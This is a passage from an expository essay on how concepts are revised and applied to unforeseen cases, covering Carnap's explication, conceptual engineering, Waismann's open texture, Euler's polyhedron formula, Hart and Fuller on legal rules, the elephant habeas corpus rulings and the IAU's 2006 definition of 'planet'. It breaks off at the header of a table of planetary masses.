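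Novick thinks a word with several meanings is usually only a minor nuisance, because people are good at telling from context which meaning a speaker intends. A microbiologist at a conference on bacteria has plenty of context, but the trustees of the woman who left money for giraffes had less, and by 2025 they could no longer ask her what she meant.

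## Explication and conceptual engineering as methods of revision

Benzer's "cistron" and Ereshefsky's "biospecies" were deliberate attempts to improve biologists' concepts. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a general method for doing this, which he called explication. It replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one for a stated purpose.

### Carnap's method

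In the first of explication's two steps, we clarify the old concept by giving examples of what it does and doesn't apply to and saying which of its uses we want to replace. For example, De Benedetto recounts that before the logician Alfred Tarski defined truth, he explained that he was interested in "true" as it occurs in "'Snow is white' is true", not in "you are a true friend".

We then propose a replacement with explicit rules for its use. Carnap judged replacements by four criteria.

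- It should be similar enough to the old concept to take over the uses we picked out.
- It should be exact, and where possible it should belong to a system of other exact concepts.
- It should be fruitful, meaning that it appears in many general laws or theorems.
- It should be as simple as the other criteria allow.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* stresses that all four are matters of degree and that there is no single correct replacement. Two people with different purposes can replace the same concept in different ways without either making a mistake.

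Carnap thought science often progresses from sorting things ("warm") to comparing them ("warmer than") and then to measuring them ("25 degrees"). De Benedetto imagines someone who compares ten buckets of water by dipping her arms into two at a time. She can rank most of them but can't tell 15 degrees from 16, or 34 from 35. Thermometer readings match every comparison she was sure of and also rank the two pairs she couldn't tell apart, so nobody who relied on the old concept loses anything.

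### Whales and fish

Carnap's example of "fish" involves a loss. In the old sense, a fish is roughly an animal that lives in water. In the zoologists' sense, it is an aquatic vertebrate with gills, and with fins for limbs. De Benedetto compares the two senses using a small imaginary zoo, scoring each animal from 0 to 10 by how much of its time it spends in water.

| Animal | Time in water | Old concept | Zoologists' concept |
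|---|---|---|---|
| Tuna, shark | 10 | Fish | Fish |
| Whale | 9 | Fish | Not a fish |
| Mudskipper | 5 | Borderline | Fish |
| Crocodile, fire salamander | 4 | Not a fish | Not a fish |
| Hippo | 2 | Not a fish | Not a fish |
| Zebra, lion | 0 | Not a fish | Not a fish |

The new concept of fish settles the case of the mudskipper, which can survive out of water for short periods. It also excludes the whale, which was a clear case of a fish in the old sense. Carnap accepted this because the new concept is more fruitful. If we know that an animal is a fish in the new sense, we can infer a good deal about its heart and skeleton. We can infer little from knowing only that it lives in water, since whales live in water but have lungs and suckle their young, as lions do.

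A concept that replaces another can later need replacing too. For example, biologists who classify animals strictly by ancestry no longer treat fish as a single group, because a lungfish is more closely related to a lion than to a tuna.

Suppose that in 1700 some islanders vowed never to let the fish of their bay die out, and they counted whales as fish. If their descendants read the vow using the zoologists' concept, they no longer have to protect the whales. Zoologists had a good reason to change the concept, since the new one helped them generalize about anatomy, but the vow had nothing to do with anatomy. Carnap's method doesn't require the descendants to adopt the new concept, because he judges a replacement only by how well it serves its intended purpose.

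### Two concepts of probability

Clarifying a concept sometimes reveals that it is really two. Carnap found that people used "probability" both for the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and for how often something happens in the long run. A detective who says that the butler is probably guilty means the degree of confirmation, since the murder happened only once and has no long-run frequency. An insurer who says that one house in 200 floods each year means the frequency, and she could be wrong about it even if she reasoned perfectly from her records. Philosophers had long argued over which account of probability was right, but Carnap thought the argument was futile because science needs both concepts.

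"Confirm" turned out to be ambiguous too. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H absolutely if P(H|E), the probability of H given E, is above some threshold. It confirms H incrementally if it makes H more likely, so that P(H|E) is greater than P(H). In 1945 Carl Hempel had shown that some seemingly plausible assumptions about confirmation imply that every statement confirms every other.

1. Rain in Paris confirms "it is raining in Paris and the Moon is made of cheese", because half of that statement has turned out to be true.
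2. Evidence that confirms a statement also confirms whatever follows from it.
3. So rain in Paris confirms that the Moon is made of cheese.

Suppose the chance of rain is one half, and the chance that the Moon is made of cheese is one in a million whether or not it rains. Learning that it is raining doubles the chance that both are true, from one in two million to one in a million, so step 1 is true of incremental confirmation. But step 2 is true only of absolute confirmation, because a statement's consequences are at least as likely as the statement itself but may not have become any more likely. The paradox comes from switching between the two senses. Carnap admitted in 1962 that he had confused them in parts of his 1950 book.

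The distinction can matter for a promise. Suppose a regulator promised parents that she would license a toy only if tests confirmed that it was safe. In the incremental sense of "confirmed", she could license a toy if tests raised its chance of being safe from 10 to 20 per cent. No parent would accept that, so once someone notices the two senses, it is obvious which one to use.

### Computability

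The standard example of a successful explication is that of effective calculability, which Carnap apparently didn't mention. A function is effectively calculable if a person could work out its values by following fixed rules, without any ingenuity and with as much paper and time as needed. In the 1930s logicians needed an exact version of this concept because they suspected that no procedure of this kind could decide which formulas of basic logic are valid, and they couldn't prove it without defining what counts as a procedure.

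In 1936 Alan Turing approached the problem by asking what a person does when calculating. Someone who adds 478 and 356 starts with 8 and 6, writes 4 and carries 1. She then adds 7, 5 and the carried 1, writes 3, carries 1 again, and finishes with 834. Even if the numbers had a thousand digits, she would look at only one column at a time and remember only whether to carry.

Turing generalized from the work of a human calculator. In the philosopher Wilfried Sieg's reconstruction, the calculator can recognize only a limited number of symbols at a glance and can change only the symbols she recognizes. Those symbols and her state of mind determine her next step. Turing argued that a simple machine, which reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape, can do anything that a person working within these limits can do. "Computable by a Turing machine" is the exact term that replaces "effectively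 calculable".

De Benedetto's account suggests several reasons why people found this convincing. Alonzo Church had already proposed another exact concept, general recursiveness. He argued that every calculation proceeds in steps and that each step is recursive, but he gave no reason to believe the second claim. Turing gave one, based on what human calculators can see and remember. His concept looks nothing like Church's, yet both apply to exactly the same functions, as does a concept that Emil Post developed. In 1953 Andrei Kolmogorov analyzed the calculation itself, without considering who carries it out, and arrived at the same functions. The new concept was also fruitful, since logicians used it to prove that the procedure they had been looking for doesn't exist.

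De Benedetto thinks Carnap's two steps, clarifying a concept and then defining it, can't explain how Turing and Kolmogorov differed, because the two men clarified the same concept in the same way. He adds a step in between, choosing which features of the concept to focus on. He compares this to photographing a landscape, where one can focus on the foreground or the background but not both.

Turing's definition of computability, unlike the zoologists' concept of fish, excludes no clear case of the older, informal concept, although the philosopher Stewart Shapiro argues that the informal concept was open-textured, meaning that its rules of use left some cases unsettled. The stated purpose of the definition still matters, because Turing analysed what people can calculate rather than what machines can. When Robin Gandy analysed machines in 1980, he had to add assumptions from physics, such as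 that no signal travels instantaneously.

A value concept would gain strong support if people who started from different assumptions arrived at definitions that agreed in every case. This hasn't happened with well-being, which some philosophers define as pleasure and others as getting what one wants. Suppose a novelist badly wants her last book to be published, and it comes out after her death. Its publication may have made her life go better if well-being is getting what one wants, but it can't have if well-being is pleasure.

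### Changing the subject

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a concept is a way "to change the subject", not to solve the philosophical problem stated with that concept. Suppose a government wants its people to be happy, and an economist proposes to replace "happy" with the answer each person gives when asked to rate their life from 0 to 10. Strawson could object that the economist was telling the government about survey answers when it had asked about happiness.

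Carnap replied that many traditional problems exist only because ordinary language is vague and ambiguous, so nothing is lost if a more precise language makes them disappear. He also denied that ordinary language has any special authority, since people could have grown up speaking a very different one. He thought any sharp line between ordinary and constructed languages would be arbitrary, because scientific language became precise gradually.

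This reply works well for Hempel's paradox, which came from an ambiguity, but less well for the government. "Happy" is vague, but confusion about language is not why people wonder whether their children are happy. They would still wonder even after the economist had cleared up every ambiguity in the word.

Later philosophers have tried to say how similar a replacement must be. De Benedetto reports Joseph Hanna's proposal that the new concept must agree with the old one in every clear case, which would rule out Carnap's own treatment of whales. Georg Brun requires agreement only in the contexts that matter for the purpose at hand, which allows zoologists to exclude whales. Brun also objects that Carnap's method treats concepts one at a time and moves only from the old concept to the new. He proposes combining it with reflective equilibrium, in which one adjusts principles and judgements about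 cases until they fit together. His version suits the islanders better than Carnap's because they could revise the concept, see what it implied for the whales, and go back.

Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck see a deeper problem. They take a fruitful concept to be one that makes our reasoning more effective and reliable. Making the new concept more fruitful in this sense tends to make it less similar to the old one, so the requirements of fruitfulness and similarity conflict. They call this conflict the paradox of adequate formalization.

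De Benedetto answers that the two criteria apply at different scales. He pictures a concept as a map on which similar things lie close together. The new map should keep the overall layout of the old one, but particular regions can change. He may be right that there are two scales, but his test of similarity rules nothing out in the example of the zoo animals. The test requires each distance on the new map to be no more than twice the old distance plus 5, and no less than half the old distance minus 5. Since no old distance is greater than 10 and no new one is greater than 3, any rearrangement passes, even one that puts the zebra among the fish and the tuna among the mammals.

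### Explication as a model of scientific change

De Benedetto also uses explication to describe how scientific concepts change. On this model, scientists replace a concept because they want a better tool for some purpose, and we can judge the change by how well the new concept serves that purpose. We judge from outside the new theory, using the old concept as the standard of comparison. This gives an answer to incommensurability, since two concepts can serve the same purpose even if neither theory can express the other's concept. A drawback is that scientific progress then depends on what scientists value.

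The explication model fits "temperature" well but fits the chemical revolution less well, because Lavoisier and his colleagues replaced a whole system of concepts that made sense only together. De Benedetto thinks one could extend explication to groups of concepts. Most values would also require this extension, since people who revise what they mean by "harm" usually have to revise what they mean by "consent" and "risk" too.

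### From explication to conceptual engineering

*Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering* (Koch, Löhr and Pinder 2023) begins with a philosopher who argues that a cyberattack by one state on another's central military targets is always an act of war. She might be describing the concept of war that people already have, or saying what war really is. Or she might be proposing a concept of war that people ought to have, in which case she is doing conceptual engineering.

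Carnap's explication is one kind of conceptual engineering, but his preferred examples came from science and logic. In *Fixing language* (2018), Cappelen points out that people in many other fields and in ordinary life also criticize concepts and try to improve them. His examples include the astronomers' redefinition of "planet", public arguments over the meaning of "marriage", and Sally Haslanger's project of revising concepts to promote social justice. Conceptual engineering in this wider sense needn't make a concept more exact or use formal language, and its purpose can be moral or political. It also often aims to change how everyone uses a word, whereas a logician can stipulate a definition and use it in proofs right away.

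### Whether anyone controls meanings

Cappelen doubts that conceptual engineers can make such changes. He thinks they are trying to change the intensions of words. Following Putnam and Kripke, he holds that intensions depend partly on experts, the history of a word's use and what the world is like. As Koch and colleagues explain, he believes these factors are too messy for anyone to understand fully and mostly beyond anyone's control. He concludes that "there isn't really any engineering".

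Philosophers call this the implementation problem. Max Deutsch argues that it poses a dilemma, because changing what a word means for everyone isn't feasible, and announcing what you yourself will mean by it is feasible but trivial.

Steffen Koch replies that groups have long-range control over meanings even though individuals don't. If enough people use a word as though it had a new meaning, it eventually acquires that meaning. The usual example is "Madagascar", which named part of the African mainland until Europeans mistakenly applied it to the island.

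Mark Pinder thinks that announcing a meaning isn't trivial. He imagines a football pundit who uses "statistician" for people who love the game in a nerdy way but never play it, and who then argues that ex-players make better referees than statisticians. If her listeners follow the argument, she has successfully engineered a concept for the occasion, and we can recognize this without a theory of meaning.

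Others think conceptual engineers don't need to change meanings. Jennifer Nado imagines a god of semantics who reveals that "marriage" can only refer to a union of a man and a woman, however people use it. She says campaigners would still try to persuade others to classify same-sex couples with other married couples, and that this is what they cared about all along. Amie Thomasson and Guido Löhr similarly hold that the aim is to change what people are entitled to say and infer, which people can do by changing social norms.

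Nado is right about people who will apply the concept themselves. If the islanders' descendants all agree to protect whales, it doesn't matter what "fish" means. But meaning matters more when someone else will apply the word later. The woman who left money for giraffes needed her trustees, and perhaps a judge, to understand "species" as she did. Pinder's method would have helped her, because she could have defined the word in her will, much as the Endangered Species Act defines it for officials.

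*Introduction to the special issue New Thoughts on Conceptual Engineering* (de Donato-Rodríguez, 2025), published in *Metaphilosophy*, describes conceptual engineering as a significant topic in current philosophy. But the debate over implementation that Koch and colleagues review relies heavily on invented cases, such as the pundit and the god of semantics. They describe only one paper, Koslow (2022), as empirically informed.

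Chemists took up Lavoisier's new names, physicists largely dropped "relativistic mass", and biologists let Benzer's "muton" and "recon" lapse. These cases suggest that a small community of specialists can change its words on purpose, at least when the new words help with its work. Cappelen could reply that Lavoisier's success doesn't show he controlled the outcome, just as winning a lottery doesn't show that the winner controlled the draw. That is a fair point about Lavoisier as an individual, but the chemists together chose to adopt his words, which fits Koch's view.

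### Three tests for staying on topic

Cappelen accepts that a word's intension can change while people keep using it to talk about the same topic. Philosophers call this topic continuity, and Strawson thought explication lacked it. Cappelen sets limits on how far a concept can change before the topic changes too, but he does not explain what a topic is. Philosophers have suggested several ways to tell whether a revision stays on topic, and "fish" is a useful case for testing them.

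One test is whether the new concept has the same function as the old one. This assumes that concepts have functions, a view that Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp defend. A naturalist who uses "fish" to predict what she will find when she dissects an animal can predict better with the zoologists' concept than with the old one. The zoologists' concept is worse for a harbour master who uses "fish" to record what the boats catch, because it leaves out whales. Whether a revision passes the test can therefore depend on who is using the concept.

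Another test is whether the two concepts have the same subject matter. Sawyer (2020), in *The Role of Concepts in Fixing Language*, argues that we can't explain topic continuity without concepts. In her view, concepts connect a word to its topic, and the topic can stay the same while the word's extension changes. That would explain why people describe the exclusion of whales as a discovery about fish and not just a change in how we talk. But if people in the seventeenth century used "fish" for anything that swims in the sea, then whales were fish in their sense, and zoologists instead discovered that whales are very unlike tuna. We can't decide between these descriptions without already knowing what the topic was.

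A third approach is to ask whether people can use the new concept to answer the questions they asked with the old one. "How do fish breathe?" used to have two answers, gills for tuna and lungs for whales, and now has a simpler one. The answer to "Is a whale a fish?" has changed from yes to no. A harbour master who asks "How many fish did the boats catch?" now has to add a separate figure for whales to get the total he wanted. This test seems the most useful of the three because people can write down their questions before anyone proposes a replacement, though they still have to decide whose questions count.

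The tests are harder to pass for a value concept, such as the economist's version of "happy". To keep the same function, the survey score has to remain a good measure of happiness once officials try to raise it. The score might be a good guide to which towns need help, but a mayor could raise it without making people happier by hinting that towns with low scores will lose their hospitals. Scientific concepts rarely face this problem, because most of the things they classify, such as fish, don't change to fit a definition.

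A happiness score keeps the subject matter of the ordinary concept only if it measures what people cared about when they wanted others to be happy. A self-reported score can fail to do this, since an unhappy man might answer 10 because his wife is in the room. Carnap could stop counting whales as fish for the sake of better generalizations, but a government that stops counting a clear case of unhappiness ignores a person who needed help.

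The test of questions requires the government to find out what people wanted to know. The score may help a minister who asks whether the new parks made people happier, but it won't help a woman who asks whether her late father was happy, because he never took the survey. The minister can use the score for his question while she keeps the old concept of happiness for hers.

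## Unforeseen cases in science, mathematics and the courts

People who revise a concept on purpose can choose which cases to think about first. More often, a case nobody had considered turns up, and people have to decide whether an old word applies to it. In 1945 the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that this could happen with most concepts we use to describe the world.

### Giant cats and radiating gold

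Waismann imagines someone who says there is a cat next door, then goes in, strokes it and hears it purr. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or an animal of a new species, and the way people have used the word "cat" doesn't determine which.

Waismann called this possibility open texture. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) traces the idea to his paper "Verifiability". *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be a thing for which neither the word's established use nor the facts settle whether the word applies.

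Waismann argues that even "gold" has open texture. A chemist could define gold exactly by the lines in its spectrum. But suppose a substance looked like gold and passed every chemical test for it, yet gave off a new kind of radiation. Waismann admits that such things don't happen, but says that they might, and that chemists had defined gold only to distinguish it from other metals and alloys.

Open texture differs from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people already use it inconsistently for colours they can see, and a paint maker can fix this with a more precise rule. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. But that rule leaves open whether to measure an astronaut on the ground or in orbit, where his spine stretches by a few centimetres. We can add a clause about astronauts, but not about cases we haven't thought of yet.

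Sometimes an unforeseen case does arise, as in the philosopher Simon Blackburn's example of "mother", which Shapiro and Roberts quote. The woman who produced the egg used to be the woman who carried the child, so nobody had to say whether producing the egg or carrying the child made her its mother. Doctors can now implant one woman's egg in another. Shapiro and Roberts suggest that people can decide the new case either way, let the word have several meanings, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

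Those remedies work well enough for doctors. But suppose a woman wrote a will in 1950 leaving her necklace to the mother of her first great-grandchild, and the child's genetic mother and gestational mother were different women. With two terms, the executor could describe the situation clearly but still wouldn't know who gets the necklace.

Putnam's account of reference suggests a reply to Waismann about gold. If "gold" names whatever has the same nature as our samples, then the radiating substance is gold if its atoms have 79 protons, and chemists can check whether they do. Shapiro and Roberts take no position on this account, but point out that it applies only in worlds sufficiently like ours. They also note that scientists aren't the only people who classify things. Biologists group tomatoes with oranges, while cooks group them with lettuce. A couple who had always deferred to chemists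 about what gold is might accept that the radiating metal is gold and still not want to wear it.

*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not satisfactorily separating points about meaning from points about knowledge. The cat example does mix the two, because it raises both a doubt about the facts (whether the animal next door will one day grow enormous) and a doubt about the word (what to call it if it does). The doubt about the word is the one that matters for value translation.

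### A polyhedron with a hole in it

Mathematics might seem safe from such surprises, because mathematicians define their terms. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler proposed that every polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, satisfies

V − E + F = 2,

where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

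Campbell's *Grappling with Monsters* mentions a picture frame as one counterexample. If the frame is made of four lengths of wood, and its front and back slope so that each length has four flat faces, it has 16 faces. Each of the four joints has four corners and four edges around it, and each length has four more edges running along it. The frame therefore has 16 corners and 32 edges, so corners minus edges plus faces is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

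In *Proofs and Refutations*, Lakatos used Euler's formula to study how mathematicians respond to unforeseen cases. The book reconstructs nineteenth-century arguments as an imaginary classroom discussion, so it is better evidence of which responses are possible than of how often mathematicians chose each one.

The simplest response, surrender, is to admit that the formula is false. Another is to deny that the frame is a polyhedron, which Lakatos called monster-barring. A mathematician who does this too freely ends up with a circular definition. *Euler's theorem under the microscope* considers defining a polyhedron as a solid that obeys the formula. The formula could then never fail, but we would learn nothing about solids from it.

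Restricting the theorem to convex solids, which have no dents or holes, is a more honest way to exclude the frame. This is safe but excludes too much, since an L-shaped block has a dent and still gives 12 − 18 + 8 = 2.

One can also reinterpret the case, a strategy that *Mathematical Monsters* (2019) lists under Lakatos's term, monster-adjusting. Johannes Kepler described a solid whose faces are 12 five-pointed stars that pass through one another. It has 12 corners and 30 edges, so corners minus edges plus faces equals −6. But if we count the 60 triangles visible on its surface as the faces, it has 32 corners and 90 edges, and the result is 2.

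A better response is to look for a hidden assumption in the proof, which the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave early in the nineteenth century.

1. Remove one face of the solid and stretch the rest out flat. V − E + F falls by 1, because one face has gone.
2. Draw diagonals until every remaining face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change.
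3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or a corner, two edges and a face, so the total still doesn't change.
4. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Putting back the face from step 1 makes 2.

The picture frame fails at step 1 because its remaining surface won't lie flat after one face is removed. A small cube standing on a larger one fails at step 2. The top face of the larger cube is a ring, and a line drawn across the ring adds an edge without cutting the face in two. For this solid, vertices minus edges plus faces is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The proof therefore assumes that the surface will lie flat once a face is removed and that no face has a hole in it.

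If the frame's front and back are flat, each is a single ring-shaped face. The frame then has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, which agrees with Euler's formula. The hole through the frame lowers the total by 2, but the two ring-shaped faces raise it by 1 each. A mathematician who had tested only flat frames would have had no reason to suspect that holes mattered.

The last response is to widen the concept. Mathematicians let V − E + F take values other than 2 and use the total, now called the Euler characteristic, to sort solids. If no face is ring-shaped, a solid with one hole gives 0 and a solid with two gives −2. The frame with sloping faces is then an ordinary solid with one hole instead of a monster.

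Mathematicians could find the hidden assumptions because they had a proof, which set out the reasons for believing the formula step by step. People rarely have a similar record of the reasons for their values. When two of the town's blessed wells turned out to carry germs, the townspeople couldn't check which reason for valuing blessed wells failed to apply to those two, because nobody had written the reasons down.

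Shapiro and Roberts (2021), in *Open Texture and Mathematics*, also link proof and rigour to mathematics' resistance to open texture. The resistance isn't complete. Shapiro (2006), in *Computability, Proof, and Open-Texture*, discusses the informal idea of computability that logicians made exact in the 1930s. Until then, nobody had needed to say whether a sum counts as computable if it would take longer than a human life to finish. Logicians decided that it does, which suited their purposes but wouldn't help someone who needs the result by a certain time.

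### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea of open texture into law. Zeifert explains in *Rethinking Hart* that Hart took the term from Waismann. In a 1958 article, Hart imagined a rule that forbids anyone to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought that a general word has a core of settled cases and a penumbra of doubtful ones, and that judges have to choose how to decide the doubtful ones.

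In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart explained why better drafting can't settle every case in advance. The people who make a rule can't foresee every combination of facts, so their aim is partly unsettled too. When they banned vehicles from a park, they pictured cars and decided that quiet was worth more than letting people drive through. They never considered whether quiet was worth more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. When such a car appears, they have to weigh the two, and doing so makes their aim more definite.

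This is a problem for anyone who hopes to translate a value by asking why people held it. Asking why helps if they had a reason that decides the new case. Hart's rule-makers may have had no such reason, and asking them about the toy car means asking them to form a new preference.

In a reply to Hart published the same year, Lon Fuller argued that we can't identify even a rule's core cases without considering what the rule is for. In his example, some patriots want to mount a Second World War military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule against vehicles forbids it.

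Fuller's other example is a rule against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger whose train is late has fallen asleep sitting upright on a bench. Another man has lain down on a bench with a pillow and blanket but hasn't fallen asleep yet. Only the passenger breaks the rule as worded, but most people would guess that it was meant for the other man.

Fuller was right that purpose can matter even when the wording is clear. It doesn't follow that words have no meaning apart from a purpose, because we had to understand "sleep" to see that the passenger was asleep. Hart could say that the rule does cover the truck and that a sensible judge would make an exception. Purposes can also conflict. A silent electric car does little harm if the park rule is meant to preserve quiet, but if the rule is meant for safety, the silence makes the car more dangerous because children won't hear it coming.

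### Wording and purpose in experiments

Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme Almeida tested how people apply such rules in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020). They compared cases in which someone violated a rule's wording, its purpose, both or neither. Wording and purpose both affected whether participants thought the person had broken the rule, but wording had the larger effect. Participants gave more weight to purpose when encouraged to answer spontaneously and followed the wording more closely when they had to reflect.

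In *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism* (2022), Hannikainen and colleagues found the same preference for wording across 15 countries, although its strength varied a good deal between them. The paper's studies had 5,794 participants in total. Legal experts relied on wording more than laypeople did. Participants also moved towards the literal meaning when a game rewarded pairs of them for giving the same answer without communicating.

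The game suggests one reason why wording outweighs purpose. People who disagree about what a rule is for can usually still predict how others will read its words. That gives the trustees of a will more reason to follow its wording than a person has to follow the wording of a vow she made to herself. But the cases were short and invented, with little at stake, and saying that someone broke a rule isn't the same as saying they did wrong. A participant could say that an ambulance breaks the park rule and still want it to drive in.

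### A stolen plane

In 1931, the United States Supreme Court had to decide whether a plane was a "vehicle" under the National Motor Vehicle Theft Act of 1919, which covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". A lower court had sentenced William McBoyle to three years in prison and a $2,000 fine for having a plane he knew to be stolen moved from Illinois to Oklahoma.

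There was a good argument for including the plane. It was self-propelled, it carried people, and it didn't run on rails. Covering planes would also have better served the law's purpose of stopping thieves from escaping across state lines.

In *McBoyle v. United States*, Justice Holmes (1931) wrote the opinion overturning the conviction. He accepted that "vehicle" could include something that flies, and noted that Congress sometimes used it that way. But he said that in everyday speech the word suggests "a thing moving on land", as does everything else on the Act's list. His other main reason was that the law should give people fair warning in words they understand, even if criminals might not study a statute before they steal. He therefore refused to extend the Act to planes, even though the same policy seemed to apply to them.

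Holmes also pointed out that planes were well known in 1919 but that nobody had mentioned them in the debates in Congress. So planes were a neglected case, unlike Waismann's giant cat, which nobody had ever seen. Congress added aircraft to the Act in 1945, according to Now I Know's *How to Sell a Stolen Plane*.

The ruling settled what "vehicle" meant in one criminal statute. It didn't show that planes aren't vehicles in general, since fair warning of a prison sentence has no bearing on what a vehicle museum should display. Someone translating a value could read a word as narrowly as Holmes did where a mistake would get someone punished, and read the same word more broadly elsewhere.

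### Elephants and habeas corpus

Habeas corpus is a legal procedure that lets a court examine whether somebody is holding a person unlawfully. In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project sought it in New York for Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo, so that she could move to a sanctuary. New York's highest court refused the request in 2022 by five votes to two, as ABA Journal's *Happy the elephant isn’t a person entitled to freedom from detention* reported.

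None of the judges disputed that elephants are intelligent and self-aware, remember things for a long time and feel empathy. They disagreed about whether this made any difference to the law.

In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*, Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) wrote for the majority that habeas corpus protects human liberty and that no court had ever applied it to an animal. She added that elephants, unlike people, can't bear legal duties, and that the petition asked for a different place of confinement instead of release. She also worried about the consequences for farming, medical research and pet ownership, and found no clear way to tell which species would qualify.

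Judge Rowan Wilson dissented. He thought it irrelevant whether Happy was a "person", because the word in New York's statute concerned procedure and didn't limit who could have habeas corpus relief. Courts had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property. He also argued that earlier cases couldn't have settled a question that nobody had raised in them. In his view, a trial court should have weighed the value of liberty to Happy against the value of her confinement to the zoo and to society.

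Judge Jenny Rivera also dissented, and called it circular for the majority to reason that humans have this right because they are human. She cited an 1879 case in which the federal government argued that Native Americans weren't "persons" under the law, and a court let them use habeas corpus anyway. The majority called the comparison between elephants and oppressed people odious. Both dissenters replied that they were only showing that habeas corpus had never depended on full legal recognition, not equating the two.

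The Colorado Supreme Court's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025) reached the same result for five African elephants, with no dissent, but for a different main reason. Habeas corpus in Colorado depends on a statute that offers it to "any person", and the judges thought the legislature would have said so plainly if it had meant to include animals. The trial judge had accepted, for the sake of argument, that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary, but this didn't change the outcome.

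The Colorado judges relied on dictionaries that define a person as a human being, and on the state's general definition of the word. The state's definition also includes corporations, governments and any "other legal entity", so it can't by itself show that "person" means only human beings. The judges' argument that so large a change should be explicit seems stronger.

These rulings are useful because the judges had to decide and to give reasons that others could criticise. In New York, the majority limited the remedy to the beings who had always had it, while the dissenters asked what it was for and would have extended it to another being who might need it. People who translate a value face similar choices but seldom leave such a full record.

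But a ruling gives an answer legal force without showing that the answer was already in the concept. If two of the New York majority had voted the other way, Happy could have pursued her case, even though the judges would have known nothing new about elephants or the history of the word "person". The majority could still say that the law had already excluded animals and that the dissenters wanted to change it, and the dissenters could still say that nobody had decided the question before.

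Both courts told the Nonhuman Rights Project to take its argument to the legislature. Judges can reasonably do this if they think elected representatives should decide the question. But someone who has promised to protect "every person in the valley" and now wonders whether that includes the elephants has nobody else to refer the question to.

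## Official redefinitions of planet and death

Judges decide whether a word covers a new case, but some organisations can redefine the word itself. Astronomers voted on a definition of "planet" in 2006, and American states have passed laws defining "death" since 1970. In both cases, people had used new equipment to find or create things that the old word didn't clearly cover.

### How Pluto stopped being a planet

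When Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1930, astronomers called it the ninth planet. In the 1990s they began to find other icy bodies with similar orbits in the Kuiper belt, a region beyond Neptune. In 2005 Mike Brown's team discovered Eris. Brown told National Geographic that Eris has more mass than Pluto, so astronomers had to either add planets or remove some.

The International Astronomical Union (IAU), which has overseen the naming of planets and moons since 1919, was responsible for choosing a definition of "planet". Ekers (2006), then the IAU's president, wrote in *IAU Planet Definition Committee* that no national or international law can enforce the IAU's decisions.

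A committee of seven published *The IAU Planet Definition Draft Resolution* on 16 August 2006, during the IAU's meeting in Prague. It would have given the solar system 12 planets by counting every body that orbited a star, was massive enough for its own gravity to make it round, and was neither a star nor a satellite. This would have added Eris, the large asteroid Ceres, and Charon, which the committee no longer classed as Pluto's moon because the two bodies circle a point in the space between them. A rival group, led by the Uruguayan astronomer Julio Fernández, wanted to require that a planet be by far the largest body in its region, which would have left eight.

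Eight days later the members voted on a compromise. Under the definition that the IAU (2006) announced, a planet is a body that

- orbits the Sun,
- has enough mass for its gravity to make it nearly round, and
- has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto fails the last condition because it shares its region with the rest of the Kuiper belt. The IAU put it in a new class of "dwarf planets", which it does not count as planets. The definition passed by such a large majority that nobody counted the votes. A separate resolution on Pluto's new status passed by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions.

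The members also rejected a proposal to call the other eight planets "classical planets". If it had passed, classical planets and dwarf planets could have been two kinds of planet, and Pluto would still have been a planet in that sense. Alan Stern, who led NASA's mission to Pluto, said on Science Friday that he had coined "dwarf planet" in 1991 to describe small planets.

### Objections to the definition

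IAU members had to be present to vote on the definition of a planet, and only about 400 of the 9,000 voted. Margot, Gladman and Yang (2024), in *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets*, also complain that the IAU revised the text in haste. The definition requires a planet to orbit the Sun, so it excludes every planet of another star. Astronomers now know of roughly 6,000 of these, according to National Geographic. The definition also doesn't say how round a planet must be or how clear its orbit must be. Some planetary scientists have pointed out that Mercury may not be quite the right shape, and that the Earth hasn't completely cleared its orbit. Read strictly, the definition would make a planet lose its status whenever a small body entered its path.

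Other critics don't want the definition to mention orbits at all. BGR's *NASA Chief Jared Isaacman Is Fighting To Make Pluto A Planet Again* quotes David Grinspoon, who thinks a body's intrinsic properties should decide whether it is a planet. It also quotes Erik Asphaug, who finds it silly that under the IAU's definition an inhabited world as massive as the Earth would not be a planet if it circled a giant planet.

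As with species, the best grouping depends on the question. A geologist might group round worlds together regardless of what they orbit, while an astronomer who studies how solar systems form might group the bodies that dominate their orbits.

### Putting a number on "cleared"

Margot and colleagues replace "has cleared" with a test of whether a body is massive enough to clear its orbit. They calculate the smallest mass that could do so within 10 billion years. For a body orbiting the Sun, that mass is

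0.0012 × a^(9/8),

where the mass is in Earths and a is the body's average distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance. For other stars, they multiply the result by the star's mass, in Suns, to the power of 5/8. The formula gives these results.

| Body | Mass (Earths) | Distance | Mass needed | Mass ÷ mass needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
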